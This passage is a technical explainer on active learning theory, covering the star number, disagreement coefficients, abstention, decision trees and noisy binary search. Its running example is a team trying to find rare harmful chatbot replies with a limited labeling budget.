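Zhu notes that even for linear classifiers, let alone neural networks, researchers have bounded θ only under additional assumptions. Real replies don't obviously satisfy any of these assumptions. A log-concave density, for example, has one hump, but replies about recipes, code and medication form separate clusters. Chatbots also give the same stock refusal many times, and all the copies have the same embedding.

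*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that fewer labels can be enough under much weaker conditions. It requires only that no plane through the origin contains a positive share of the replies, and that every small range of directions, or its mirror image, contains some. Given an unlimited pool and noiseless labels, about d·log(1/ε) labels are then enough, up to further logarithmic factors in d, even if the replies are clustered or unevenly distributed. If either condition fails, there are distributions for which a pool-based learner again needs on the order of 1/ε labels.

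Strictly speaking, text embeddings fail both conditions. There are only finitely many replies of a given length, so their embeddings can't fill every range of directions. If 2% of the replies are the same refusal, any plane through that refusal's embedding contains at least 2% of the pool. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for the team, although Sharma points out that many distributions that violate the conditions are still easy.

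The size of the pool is a more practical obstacle. The number of unlabeled replies that Sharma's method inspects grows exponentially with d, even when the replies are spread uniformly. For any pool size fixed in advance, there is also a distribution that meets both conditions but under which the learner must request at least 1/(10ε) labels. Informative replies exist under that distribution, but they are so rare that the pool almost certainly contains none.

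Heavy tails, which put more replies far from the center, can have the same effect. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions* (Balcan and Zhang, 2017) extended the margin-based method to some densities that fall off as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. Sharma found how heavy the tails can be before a fixed pool no longer guarantees a logarithmic label count. Just past that point, the worst distributions require on the order of ε^(−(d−2)/d) labels. For d = 100, the exponent is −0.98, so the count grows almost as fast as 1/ε.

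It is also doubtful that a single plane separates harmful from acceptable replies, and a learner that queries near its current boundary may never test this assumption. Cohn and colleagues showed this problem with a small neural network. The positive items formed two separate regions, and the first random sample contained none from the second. They then queried only items with uncertain outputs, between 0.1 and 0.9. After ten rounds, the queries had refined the first region but missed the second, where the network was confidently wrong. The full region of disagreement would have included the missed area, because other networks that fit the same labels would have classified it as positive.

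The margin-based method carries the same risk if some harmful replies lie far from the plane on its acceptable side. Using 100 of the 500 labels on randomly chosen replies would give the team a 63% chance of seeing at least one such reply if such replies make up 1% of the pool, but only a 10% chance if they make up 0.1%.

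## A small pocket of harm inside acceptable behavior

A learner that queries only near its current boundary can miss harmful replies that lie elsewhere. In the simplest case, those replies form one narrow pocket on a single scale. Suppose the company has stopped its chatbot from producing toxic replies, and the team draws a new pool of a million replies. The only harmful ones in the pool are 100 polite replies that explain how to hide an eating disorder. Their wording is similar, so the toxicity scorer gives them neighboring ranks, from 612,345 to 612,444.

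Each candidate in the hypothesis class now labels one unbroken interval of the ranking harmful and everything else acceptable, except for one candidate that labels nothing harmful. This class is barely more flexible than the class of cut-offs, with a VC dimension of 2 instead of 1. Intervals can label any two replies in all four possible ways, but they can't label the outer two of three replies harmful and the middle one acceptable. A passive learner therefore needs only about twice as many labels as for a cut-off, but an active learner may need hundreds of times as many.

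### Searching for the pocket

Suppose the team knows that the pocket contains exactly 100 replies. The pocket could start at any of 999,901 ranks. If the reviewer judges the reply at rank 500,000 acceptable, the team can rule out only the 100 starting ranks that would have put that reply in the pocket. That is about one in 10,000 of the candidates, whereas each answer in the search for a cut-off ruled out half.

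A query at an arbitrary rank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning "harmful." That answer would leave only 100 positions, but it is so unlikely that the first query provides about 0.0015 bits of information on average. The team needs 20 bits to single out one position.

CAL, the method that skips every label it can infer, doesn't help if pockets can have any width. Even after thousands of "acceptable" answers, each reply that the team hasn't queried could still be a pocket by itself, so CAL can't infer its label and has to query it.

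The team's best strategy is to query every hundredth reply. A pocket of 100 consecutive replies can't fit between two queries, so 10,000 queries are certain to hit it, and the average is about 5,000 if all positions are equally likely. In the example, the team gets its first "harmful" label at rank 612,400, on query 6,124. Random querying would take about 10,000 queries on average, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of success. In general, finding a pocket that covers a share w of the pool takes up to 1/w evenly spaced queries, or ln(1/δ)/w random ones for a 1 − δ chance of success.

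The rest is quick. The reviewer has already accepted the reply at rank 612,300, so the pocket's lower edge is at one of 100 ranks, and binary search finds it in at most seven queries. If the team doesn't know the pocket's length, it checks rank 612,500 and needs at most seven more queries for the upper edge. In all, the team makes about 6,140 queries, of which 15 locate the edges. Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, analyze a version that queries random replies until the first harmful one and then runs a binary search on each side. Its cost is roughly

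1/w + 2 log₂(1/ε).

The team can skip the search if ε is larger than w, since calling everything acceptable is then accurate enough. If it cares about harms this rare, it has to set ε below 0.0001. At that tolerance, locating a cut-off takes 14 queries and locating a pocket takes 10,000.

### The star number

The star number explains this difference, which the VC dimension does not. For example, a hypothesis class might contain a rule h₀ that accepts all of ten replies, and ten other rules that each reject a different one of those replies and accept the other nine. If h₀ is drawn in the middle with a line to each of the other rules, the result is a star with ten points. The star number s is the number of points in the largest star that the hypothesis class contains.

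Formally, s is the largest number for which there are items x₁, …, xₛ and candidate rules h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that each hᵢ disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ and on no other item in the list. The central rule h₀ may label some of these items harmful, and the rules may disagree in any way on items outside the list. If the list can be arbitrarily long, s is infinite. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) gives an equivalent description in which the s items can be labeled so that some candidate fits every label, and if any one label is flipped, some candidate fits the new set. A learner that knows all but one of these labels therefore can't infer the last.

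The eight draft policies from the search for a cut-off illustrate the definition. When the drafts covered all combinations of three topics, the star number was 3, and three queries were enough. When each draft forbade one topic that the others allowed, the star number was 7, and the search took up to seven queries. The draft against lock-picking is the center of such a star because, on replies about the other seven topics, each remaining draft differs from it only on the topic that draft forbids.

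Hanneke and Yang work out the star number for several common classes:

- For cut-offs on a single score, s = 2. A small move of the cut-off can flip the nearest reply on either side. To flip a reply farther away, the cut-off has to pass the nearer one and flip it too.
- For intervals of any width, s is infinite. However many replies the team lists, each could be the only harmful one on the list.
- For intervals that cover at least a share w of the scale, s is between 2/w and 2/w + 2, rounded down. The factor of 2 arises because replies in the star can be just over w/2 apart. An interval of width w centered on one of them stops just short of both neighbors. With w = 1/10,000, s is about 20,000.
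- For straight lines in a plane, and for planes in any higher dimension, s is infinite if the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin.

The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension, because any set of items that the class can label in every possible way forms a star. It can be far larger, as it is for intervals.

### Upper and lower bounds for any class

For the realizable case, Hanneke and Yang proved that the star number and the VC dimension together nearly determine the worst-case label complexity. Let |H| be the number of candidates and n the number of labels that the best active learner needs. For any ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, up to constant factors,

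max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, |H|) } ≤ n ≤ min{ s, d/ε, s·d/log s } · log(1/ε).

On the left, the log term reflects the limit of one bit per answer, and d reflects the flexibility of the class. The new term, min(s, 1/ε), can be explained with a star of 10,000 replies. Suppose that users receive only these replies, all equally often, and that one of them, chosen at random, is the only exception to h₀. Missing it gives an error of 0.0001, so a learner with a slightly lower tolerance has to find it. An answer about any other reply rules out only that reply. After 5,000 queries, there is a 50% chance that the learner hasn't found the exception and can only guess. It needs about 9,500 queries to succeed with 95% probability.

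The same argument works for a star with any number of replies s. Only about 1/ε replies can each carry a share ε of the traffic, so the count is limited to the smaller of s and about 1/ε.

The upper bound uses another property of stars. In any set of labeled replies, however large, some s of them imply everything the whole set does about the boundary. Labeling a well-chosen batch of disputed replies, with a size proportional to s, therefore halves the region of disagreement. Log₂(1/ε) batches bring the region below ε, using on the order of s·log(1/ε) labels in total. The learner can use unlabeled replies to choose a batch that will work whatever labels the reviewer gives, so δ doesn't appear in the bound.

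If the star number s is finite, then once ε is below 1/s, each further halving of ε adds at most one batch. If s is infinite, the count keeps growing in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for random labels. The table gives the binary search count for cut-offs and, for the two classes of pockets, min(s, 1/ε) without constants.

| ε | Cut-offs (s = 2) | Pockets covering at least 1/10,000 (s ≈ 20,000) | Pockets of any width (s infinite) |
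|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 17 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 20,000 is accurate only up to a constant, since 10,000 evenly spaced queries find any pocket of that width. In general, the lower and upper bounds can differ by a factor of about d as well as the logarithm. Hanneke and Yang give examples of classes near each bound, so closing the gap would require some quantity besides s and d. The theorem assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and with enough label noise the difference between finite and infinite s nearly disappears.

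### The same problem in an embedding

A richer description of the replies may not make the pocket easier to find, because a linear classifier on just two numbers can reproduce the interval problem exactly. Wrapping the ranking of a million replies around a circle, with the reply of rank k at an angle of 0.00036° × k, turns the pocket of 100 replies into an arc of 0.036°. A straight line that crosses the circle just outside the two ends of the arc separates the pocket from everything else.

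Every interval of the ranking corresponds to a line in this way, so a learner that can locate any line can also locate any interval. The lower bound for intervals therefore applies to lines. It also applies to planes in higher dimensions, because the replies may all lie on a circle there too. The line in the example cuts off a sliver with a depth of one twenty-millionth of the circle's radius, and the other replies give no clue to where it is.

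Lines through the origin in two dimensions avoid the problem, because each one splits any circle around the origin in half. Allowing lines that miss the origin brings the problem back. A team looking for rare harm needs those lines, because a boundary that puts half the replies on each side can't isolate one harmful reply in 10,000.

This result is consistent with the low counts for margin-based learning, which assume a well-behaved distribution and a plane through its center, whereas the star number s describes the worst distribution. The disagreement coefficient θ depends on the distribution, and Hanneke and Yang proved that its largest value over all distributions is exactly min(s, 1/ε). The interval class shows how θ can reach 1/ε. If the true rule accepts everything, every reply lies in some pocket of share r, however small r is. So for every reply in the pool, some candidate within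 distance r of the true rule rejects it.

Several other measures have the same worst case. One is the splitting index, which Dasgupta introduced in 2005 to measure how many pairs of clearly different candidates a good query is sure to separate. Another is the teaching dimension, the number of labeled examples a teacher who knows the boundary must show a student. To teach the rule that nothing is harmful, the teacher must show every reply. Researchers developed these measures separately, for different algorithms, and some had no known formal relation before Hanneke and Yang's proof.

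When harm is rare, a plane takes many labeled queries to locate, even if the distribution of replies is favorable. Balcan and colleagues study replies spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with a plane that may sit anywhere. They show that θ is at most of order √d/λ, where λ is the share of replies in the smaller cap that the plane cuts off. When λ is one half, this is the √d that applies to planes through the center. When λ is 1/10,000, the bound is 5,000 times higher. At least a large part of that increase reflects growth in θ itself, because other caps of the same size differ from the true one on at most a share 2λ of replies and together cover the whole sphere. If ε is below 2λ, θ is therefore at least 1/(2λ), or 5,000.

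### The cost for one fixed pocket

The 1/ε lower bound assumes a different worst case for each tolerance ε, with a pocket that shrinks as ε does but stays just large enough to matter. A real chatbot's pocket has some fixed width w, so the number of queries needed to find it, on the order of 1/w, doesn't depend on ε. Only the number needed to locate its edges grows as ε falls. Once the learner has found the pocket, cutting ε tenfold adds about seven queries, while a passive learner needs ten times as many labels.

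Balcan and colleagues proved a general version of this observation. For any class with a finite VC dimension, any distribution of items and any passive algorithm, there is an active algorithm that needs fewer labels once ε is small enough, and the ratio of its label count to the passive count goes to zero as ε shrinks. This holds for every true boundary except those for which the passive count stops growing. It implies that the active count for a fixed boundary always grows more slowly than 1/ε. Their construction required knowing the distribution, but Hanneke (2011) removed that requirement in *Activized Learning*.

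One of their techniques divides the class into parts that are easier to search. For intervals, one part contains only the rule that nothing is harmful, which needs no labels, and another contains the intervals with positive width. The learner searches each part separately, then compares the resulting classifiers by requesting labels where they disagree. With more parts, the same method can handle several pockets. The number of labels needed then depends on the narrowest harmful or acceptable stretch, so a thin band of acceptable replies inside a harmful region is as hard to find as a thin pocket of harm.

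The improvement over 1/ε can be tiny. Balcan and colleagues construct a class in which the harmful items form a single path down an infinite tree. Each harmful item has exactly one harmful child, and the number of children grows so quickly that the learner needs about 1/√ε labels at arbitrarily small tolerances. Other trees bring the count arbitrarily close to 1/ε, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

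Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), settled which speeds are possible. They look at the expected error after n queries and distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A uniform guarantee uses the same constants for every distribution and every true boundary. A universal guarantee, such as

expected error ≤ C · e^(−cn),

allows C and c to depend on both. Noiseless learning problems then fall into exactly four groups. The error can fall as fast as one likes, exponentially, slightly faster than 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. For intervals, the best uniform rate is 1/n, but the universal rate is exponential.

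The exponential group differs from the slower ones because large stars can't keep reappearing after the learner has found an exception. With intervals, the first harmful reply leaves two cut-offs to locate, one on each side, and the star number drops to 4. With planes, a learner can keep resolving stars and facing larger ones without end, so the universal rate is only slightly better than 1/n under some distributions.

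For rare harms, the constant c is so small that the error falls slowly. The probability that n random queries all miss the pocket is about e^(−wn), and the error stays at w until one of them hits it. So c is about w, or 1/10,000 in the example. The expected error still falls exponentially, but it takes 10,000 labels to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

### When the team can stop

A team can have the right answer without being able to confirm it. Suppose a second chatbot produces no harmful replies, and the team queries every 2,000th reply in each chatbot's pool of a million, which makes 500 queries per chatbot. Every answer for the second chatbot is "acceptable". If the position of the pocket is random, there is a 95% chance that every answer for the first chatbot is "acceptable" too. If that happens, the team concludes that neither chatbot produces harmful replies. It is right about the second,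 as it would have been without any queries, but it has missed all 100 harmful replies from the first. Because the two sets of answers are identical, the team can't use them to tell which chatbot has the pocket. It can conclude only that neither has a pocket of 2,000 or more harmful replies.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define two kinds of label complexity. The verifiable kind is the number of labels an algorithm needs to produce both a classifier and an upper bound on its error, where, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct and no higher than ε. The unverifiable kind, which they call the true sample complexity, is the number of labels needed for the classifier's error to be at most ε, even if no one can confirm it. In passive learning the two usually differ by at most a constant factor.

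For the chatbot without a pocket, the unverifiable count is zero and the verifiable count is about 1/ε. At ε = 0.00001, the team would need about 100,000 "acceptable" answers to confirm its initial guess. For the chatbot with the pocket, both counts are around 10,000 if there can be only one pocket, because finding it and its edges proves that everything else is acceptable. If there might be a second, the team has to keep searching, and ruling it out again takes on the order of 1/ε labels.

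Balcan and colleagues conclude that active learning almost always helps, with large gains in all but a few contrived problems. This is true of the unverifiable count as ε goes to zero, but a team looking for rare harm usually has to set a budget first, and it can't calculate when the fast phase will begin because it doesn't know w. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their two counts no longer differ if the bound isn't allowed to depend on the unknown boundary. The team then needs about 1/ε labels, unless it can assume a minimum width for the pocket.

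The team could also search a smaller pool in which the pocket is less rare. Suppose it suspects that the chatbot gives bad advice about food and weight, and 50,000 of the million replies concern those topics. If all 100 harmful replies are in this pool, they make up one in 500 of it, and they are still next to each other in the ranking. Querying every hundredth reply in the pool then takes 500 labels, exactly the team's budget, and will find the pocket. This works only for kinds of harm that the team thinks to look for. If a user had already complained about the reply at rank 612,400, the team could have skipped the search and found both edges with at most 39 queries.

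## Neural networks and decision trees

A narrow pocket of harm takes many queries to find because an "acceptable" verdict on one reply leaves the labels of nearly all the others uncertain. A very flexible classifier causes the same problem across the whole pool. Modern safety classifiers are usually neural networks, and many have enough weights to fit almost any labeling of their training data. If, for every possible labeling of the team's million replies, the hypothesis class contains a network that fits it, then 999,999 labels don't determine the last one, and CAL has to query them all.

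### Why d and s become too large

For a standard network with W weights in L layers, the VC dimension d is at least of order WL·log(W/L). For a small network with a million weights in ten layers, d is therefore about 100 million, ignoring constants. The passive benchmark d/ε is then ten billion labels at ε = 0.01, or 10,000 times the team's pool. Even if the team chooses its queries, the pool is too small in the worst case, because every active learner then needs on the order of d labels. The star number s is infinite for these networks, since they can reproduce any plane, including planes that miss the origin.

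In practice, people often train fairly accurate networks on few labels. The bounds are correct, but they also cover labelings that look like random noise, which no reviewer would produce. A useful bound needs an assumption about how harm varies from one reply to the next.

### Assuming that harm varies smoothly

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, use such an assumption to prove the first near-optimal label counts for neural networks, a result also in Zhu's dissertation. Each reply x is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, and η(x) is the probability that a reviewer calls it harmful. The best possible classifier labels a reply harmful when η(x) is above one half, and ε is how much the learned classifier's error exceeds that classifier's.

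The smoothness assumption is that η has derivatives up to order α, none larger than 1. With α = 1, for example, changing one of the D numbers by 0.1 changes η by at most 0.1. The noise assumption, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, limits the number of borderline replies. For every τ above zero,

P( |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ τ ) ≤ c·τ^β.

With c = β = 1, at most 10% of replies have an η between 0.4 and 0.6, and at most 1% have one between 0.49 and 0.51. A larger β means fewer borderline replies. If β is zero, the condition rules nothing out, and the active count grows as fast as the passive one.

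These assumptions determine how big the network has to be. A network with about κ^(−D/α) weights can match any such η to within κ, so its boundary is wrong only on replies whose η is within κ of one half. Those replies make up a share of at most cκ^β, and each mistake adds at most 2κ to the expected error, so the total excess is of order κ^(1+β). Setting κ = ε^(1/(1+β)) brings the excess down to order ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the VC dimension of this class of networks is then ε^(−D/(α(1+β))).

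The team can then run NeuralCAL, which applies the approach of A² to networks of this size. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

θ · ε^(−(D + 2α)/(α(1 + β)))

labels, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. A passive learner needs ε^(−(D + 2α + αβ)/(α(1 + β))). In both expressions D is in the exponent. The table gives the counts for α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, without constants.

| Numbers per reply (D) | Random labels | Active learning, if θ is constant |
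|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10⁸ | 10⁷ |
| 100 | 10⁵³ | 10⁵² |

Every two extra numbers per reply multiply both counts by ten, while choosing the queries saves at most a factor of ten, whatever D is. That saving disappears when θ is at its maximum. A better algorithm could not reduce the active count much under these assumptions, because the count already matches a known lower bound, apart from θ and logarithmic factors.

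If η were much smoother, the formula would give a lower active count. When α equals D, the exponent falls to 3/2 and the count is 1,000 for any D. But for D = 100, this requires η to have small derivatives up to order 100, and the constants left out of the formula may grow with both α and D.

A different kind of regularity looks more promising. Zhu and Nowak also analyze the Radon BV² space, a class of functions that a single layer of ReLU units can approximate efficiently. These units, which many networks use, output zero until a weighted sum of their inputs passes a cut-off and then rise linearly. If η belongs to this space, the exponent becomes (4D + 6)/((1 + β)(D + 3)), which never exceeds 4/(1 + β). With D = 100, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the count of labeled queries is about 8,700 instead of 10⁵², again leaving out θ and constants. Whether reviewers' judgments of chatbot replies have this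 form is an open empirical question.

The size of θ for networks is mostly unknown. Zhu and Nowak show that active learning eventually beats passive learning if the items come from a countable list, as texts do, but their result doesn't establish how small ε has to be before this happens. NeuralCAL also requires α and β to be known in advance. It must also check whether any two surviving networks disagree about a reply, and the only general method is to go through all of them.

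### Letting the classifier decline

Much of the labeling effort goes to replies on which reviewers are almost evenly split. To tell whether a reply's η is 0.51 or 0.49, the team needs on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, independent judgments, but the wrong choice raises the error on that reply by only two percentage points.

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, let the classifier decline such replies. They score it by a measure that C. K. Chow proposed in 1970:

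P(wrong label) + (1/2 − γ) · P(abstention).

At γ = 0.01, abstaining counts as 0.49 of a mistake, barely less than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. Suppose the team sets γ = 0.1, and the classifier mislabels 10,000 of the million replies and abstains on 30,000. Its Chow error is 1% plus 0.4 × 3%, or 2.2%.

The learner has to come within ε of the best classifier that never abstains. The result depends on this benchmark. If the benchmark classifier could abstain too, the learner would have to determine whether η is just above or just below the point where abstaining becomes better than labeling, and that again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

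The algorithm works with functions that predict η. It keeps all those that fit the answers so far about as well as the best one, measured by squared error, and finds the lowest and highest prediction that any of them makes for a new reply. With γ = 0.1, it treats replies as follows:

- If the predictions run from 0.45 to 0.58, they all lie within γ of one half, so the classifier abstains and the team saves a query.
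- If they run from 0.62 to 0.90, every remaining function calls the reply harmful, so the classifier does too.
- If they run from 0.35 to 0.70, the team asks a reviewer.

The team therefore asks only when the predictions span more than γ, and this becomes rare as answers accumulate. If the true η is among the candidate functions, the number of queries is about

(θᵥ · p / γ²) · polylog(1/ε),

where polylog(1/ε) is a power of log(1/ε), p is the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical outputs, and θᵥ is a disagreement coefficient for predicted probabilities. The savings over passive learning are exponential in the sense that 1/ε appears only inside a logarithm, with no limit on how many replies are borderline. For linear functions of D numbers, θᵥ is at most D for every distribution of replies, so the clusters and repeated refusals that undermine other guarantees for text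 embeddings do no damage here. The algorithm is also practical to run, since it needs only a routine for least-squares fitting, which gradient descent approximates for a network.

The drawback is that this requires a large fixed number of labels. With D = 100 and γ = 0.1, θᵥ·p/γ² is about a million before logarithmic factors, which is as many labels as the team has replies. Even with only ten numbers per reply, a budget of 500 labels would force γ up to about 0.45, ignoring logarithms and constants. The classifier could then decline any reply on which fewer than 95% of reviewers agree.

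For neural networks, the number of labels needed for a given γ can grow exponentially with D, and Zhu and Nowak proved that this is unavoidable even when η is a constant plus a single ReLU unit. One such unit can raise the probability of harm in a small corner of the space and leave it constant elsewhere. The number of corners grows exponentially with D, so the learner again has to search for a pocket. Abstention removes the difficulty of borderline replies, but it doesn't make rare regions easier to find.

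It does prevent a common waste of labels. Suppose reviewers split exactly evenly on a large group of sarcastic replies. Either label is as good as the other, but a learner that asks about every reply it can't classify will keep asking about these, because no number of answers can establish a majority for either label. Zhu and Nowak construct problems on which every learner of this type still has an excess error of order 1/B after B labels, while their algorithm reaches a much smaller excess error ε with the same number of labels.

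### What abstaining would mean for a safety filter

A filter has to do something with each reply, so the team has to decide what happens when it abstains. The team could send the declined replies to people, but in the example above that means 30,000 replies, sixty times the labeling budget, and new ones would arrive as long as the chatbot runs. Blocking them all would withhold many replies that about half of reviewers would accept. Choosing at random whether to block each one adds at most γ times the share of declined replies to the error, here 0.1 × 3%, or 0.3 percentage points. That is tolerable as an average, but a random decision is hard to defend in any single case. Chow's measure also counts a missed harmful reply and a wrongly blocked one as equally bad, which few safety teams would.

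This abstaining filter also labels unfamiliar input rather than declining it. Zhu and Nowak guarantee "proper abstention", meaning that the classifier declines a reply only if η really is within γ of one half. Suppose a new kind of request appears after training, and the surviving functions' predictions for the reply range from 0.1 to 0.9. That range extends beyond the band around one half, so the classifier labels the reply using whichever function fits the old answers best. To catch novel harms, a team would need a separate rule that sends replies with a wide range of predictions to a person.

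### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a reply by a series of questions about one feature at a time, such as whether its toxicity score is above 0.6 and then whether its medical-risk score is above 0.3. Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan had argued in 2010 that trees split into subclasses with finite disagreement coefficients when the data are evenly spread, but they didn't calculate any. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, proved the first explicit bound. For trees that ask at most k questions about any reply, and a pool of n replies, θ is at most of order

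(ln n)^k.

For a million replies, this is about 190 when k = 2 and 2,600 when k = 3, ignoring constants. The proof requires that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and that the replies fill a regular grid of feature values.

Without the limit on repeated questions, a tree can cut out a narrow band. Suppose the million replies fill a grid of 1,000 toxicity levels by 1,000 medical-risk levels. With two questions, whether toxicity is above level 611 and whether it is above level 612, a tree can reject a single row and accept everything else. Only 0.1% of the pool is classified differently by this tree and one that accepts everything. But a similar tree can reject any other row, and the rows together cover the whole pool, so θ is about 1,000. In general, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show that θ is at least of order n^(1/D) for n replies and D features. With ten features and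 a million replies that is only about 4, so the theorem doesn't establish how many more labels are needed in a pool of that size when questions can repeat.

θ can be even larger without the grid assumption. Suppose two scores, for toxicity and insult, always rise together, so that the replies lie along a diagonal. A tree can then isolate any single reply, without repeating a feature, by testing whether toxicity is above one level and whether insult is above the next. Any reply could therefore be the only harmful one, so θ is of order n, here a million. This is a realistic concern because real safety scores often rise and fall together.

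The grid condition can be relaxed slightly. If some points count up to λ times as much as others, θ grows by a factor of at most λ². But the grid can't have holes, and with ten levels per feature, filling it takes a million replies for six features and ten billion for ten.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues combine their bound with an algorithm that aims for an error of at most (1 + ε) times that of the best tree. If the best tree is wrong on 0.2% of replies and ε = 0.5, the target is 0.3%. If the best tree is perfect, the algorithm has to find a perfect one. This is hard because nobody knows the best tree's error in advance, and estimating a very small error takes many labels.

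For a single cut-off, the algorithm gets around this with a noise-tolerant version of binary search. It labels a small random batch from the interval that could contain the cut-off, drops every cut-off that is clearly worse than another, and checks whether the interval has shrunk by half. If it hasn't, even the best cut-off must be wrong on at least a sixteenth of that interval. An error that large is easy to estimate, so the algorithm stops searching and picks the best cut-off using one larger batch, whose size is about 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. In tests on ten million items with 10% label noise, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with much smaller batches than the proof requires.

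For trees, the number of labels the same method needs grows only as a power of ln n, but the power is high. With k = 2, six features and a million replies, the first term of the bound alone exceeds 40 million labels before constants. The result shows that shallow trees on grid-like data avoid the worst case as pools grow, but it can't help plan a budget of 500 labels. It also covers only single trees, while many practical systems combine hundreds.

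### Fitting probabilities with an imperfect model

The abstention algorithm is one of a family of regression methods in which the learner fits a function to the probability of harm and derives the boundary from that function. Most guarantees for these methods assume that the true probability of harm, η, is one of the candidate functions. Zhu and Nowak relax this assumption only slightly, allowing every prediction to be off by up to ε.

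*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) replaces the assumption with a weaker one. The best-fitting candidate must put each reply on the correct side of one half, and it must be at least somewhat confident wherever η is far from one half. Suppose reviewers call insults harmful 90% of the time and crude jokes 60% of the time. A model that predicts 70% and 55% can meet the weaker assumption despite its inaccurate probabilities, because it correctly labels both as harmful.

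Active learning makes the condition harder to meet, because the learner's choices change the data it fits. A model may be on the correct side of one half when fitted to the whole pool but not when fitted only to the disputed replies. The condition therefore has to hold for every subset of replies that the learner might concentrate on. The algorithm also builds its classifier from several functions, using each where it is confident, instead of looking for one good function for the whole pool.

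Predicted probabilities also require a different way of choosing queries, because two functions rarely give a reply exactly the same probability and so there is no clear region on which all candidates agree. In *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*, Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025) extend the weighting method of Price and Zhou. They query the reply on which the candidates' predictions differ most from their average, and they ask for two independent judgments of it. To see why they ask for two, suppose half the weight is on a function that predicts 100%, half is on one that predicts 0%, and the truth is 50%. The average prediction is already correct, so a single answer gives the true function no expected advantage. But if they get two answers and the answers differ, both wrong functions are ruled out.

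The method needs a number of labels at most polynomial in the number the best possible method needs on the same problem, times D² and logarithmic factors. In one example, N items lie on a scale and the probability of a positive label rises from near 0 to near 1 within a few steps. An active learner needs about log N · log log N labels there, while a passive learner, which gets labels for random items, needs on the order of N. The guarantee still assumes that the true η is among the candidates.

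### Which assumptions a team can check

The conditions for decision trees are the easiest to check. The team can forbid repeated questions when it builds the tree, and it can count the empty cells of the grid without using any labels. In principle it can also compute θ from the unlabeled pool, since the definition involves only the candidate boundaries and the items. That calculation is infeasible for a neural network.

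Checking the noise condition requires several judgments of the same reply. If the team used its whole budget to have 20 reviewers judge each of 25 random replies, each estimate of η near one half would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether borderline replies are common, but not how their share shrinks very close to one half, which is what β describes. Two replies with nearly identical embeddings and opposite verdicts, perhaps because one contains the word "not", are evidence against smoothness, but finding no such pairs is only weak evidence for it. The team also can't test a regression model on every subset of replies, but it can ask several people about a sample of declined replies and check whether they disagree.

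Pretraining might explain why networks need far fewer labels than these bounds suggest. A language model trained on large amounts of text may embed replies so that harm depends on only a few directions. If four directions mattered instead of 100, the active count in the table would fall from 10⁵² to 10,000. This is a hypothesis, since none of the theorems above models pretraining. Zhu and Nowak offer a different explanation, abstention, for the good results seen in practice.

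If the team freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer on 768 numbers, the hypothesis class shrinks and d falls from billions to about 769. If it adjusts all the weights, d stays in the billions, and any saving has to come from training that reaches only a small part of the class. But a frozen network may assign almost the same embedding to ordinary diet advice and advice on hiding an eating disorder, in which case no final layer can separate the two, however many labels the team buys.

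## Annotators who disagree

Even if a classifier can separate diet advice from advice on hiding an eating disorder, reviewers may disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Suppose three of five reviewers call a reply about fasting before a wedding harmful, and the other two call it acceptable. The number of extra queries the team needs depends on why the reviewers disagree.

### Three causes of a split

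Reviewers sometimes make careless mistakes, for instance by reading too fast. Asking more reviewers and taking the majority answer reduces these errors. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority answer is wrong about 10% of the time with three reviewers, 6% with five, and 1% with eleven.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't resolve a difference in values. If 60% of all possible reviewers think fasting tips are harmful and 40% don't, a thousand more verdicts will show which side is larger, but at least 40% of reviewers will disagree with whichever label the team picks.

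The reviewers may also agree with each other when no hypothesis in the class fits their labels. For example, they may all reject insults except in quotations from news reports, while the toxicity scorer can't detect quotations. Then no cut-off on the score reproduces their labels, and the reviewers would give the same answers if asked again.

All three causes enter the formulas the same way, by raising ν, the error rate of the best boundary. The team can tell them apart by asking some reviewers about the same replies again a few weeks later. If reviewers slip 20% of the time, one person's two answers differ 32% of the time, as often as the answers of two different people. If reviewers split 60–40 because their values differ, each person repeats the same answer, but two people differ 48% of the time. If the answers match in both comparisons and the best classifier still makes mistakes, the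 class is the cause.

### Binary search with unreliable answers

A binary search can recover from reviewers' mistakes if each answer makes one half of the range less likely instead of eliminating it. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes such a method, which Horstein devised for sending a number over an unreliable channel. The learner assigns a probability to every possible cut-off and always queries the median, the point with half the probability on each side. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, the side the answer favors gets 80% of the probability and the other side keeps 20%.

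Suppose the true cut-off is just above rank 970,000, and the first reviewer mistakenly calls the reply at rank 500,000 harmful. The median moves down to rank 312,500, where the next reviewer correctly answers "acceptable". It then moves up to rank 429,688, where the answer is again "acceptable". These two answers move the fourth query to rank 511,719, in the half that ordinary binary search would have permanently ruled out.

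If β is the slip rate (unrelated to the exponent β in Tsybakov's noise condition), the search takes about

log₂(1/ε) / (1 − H(β))

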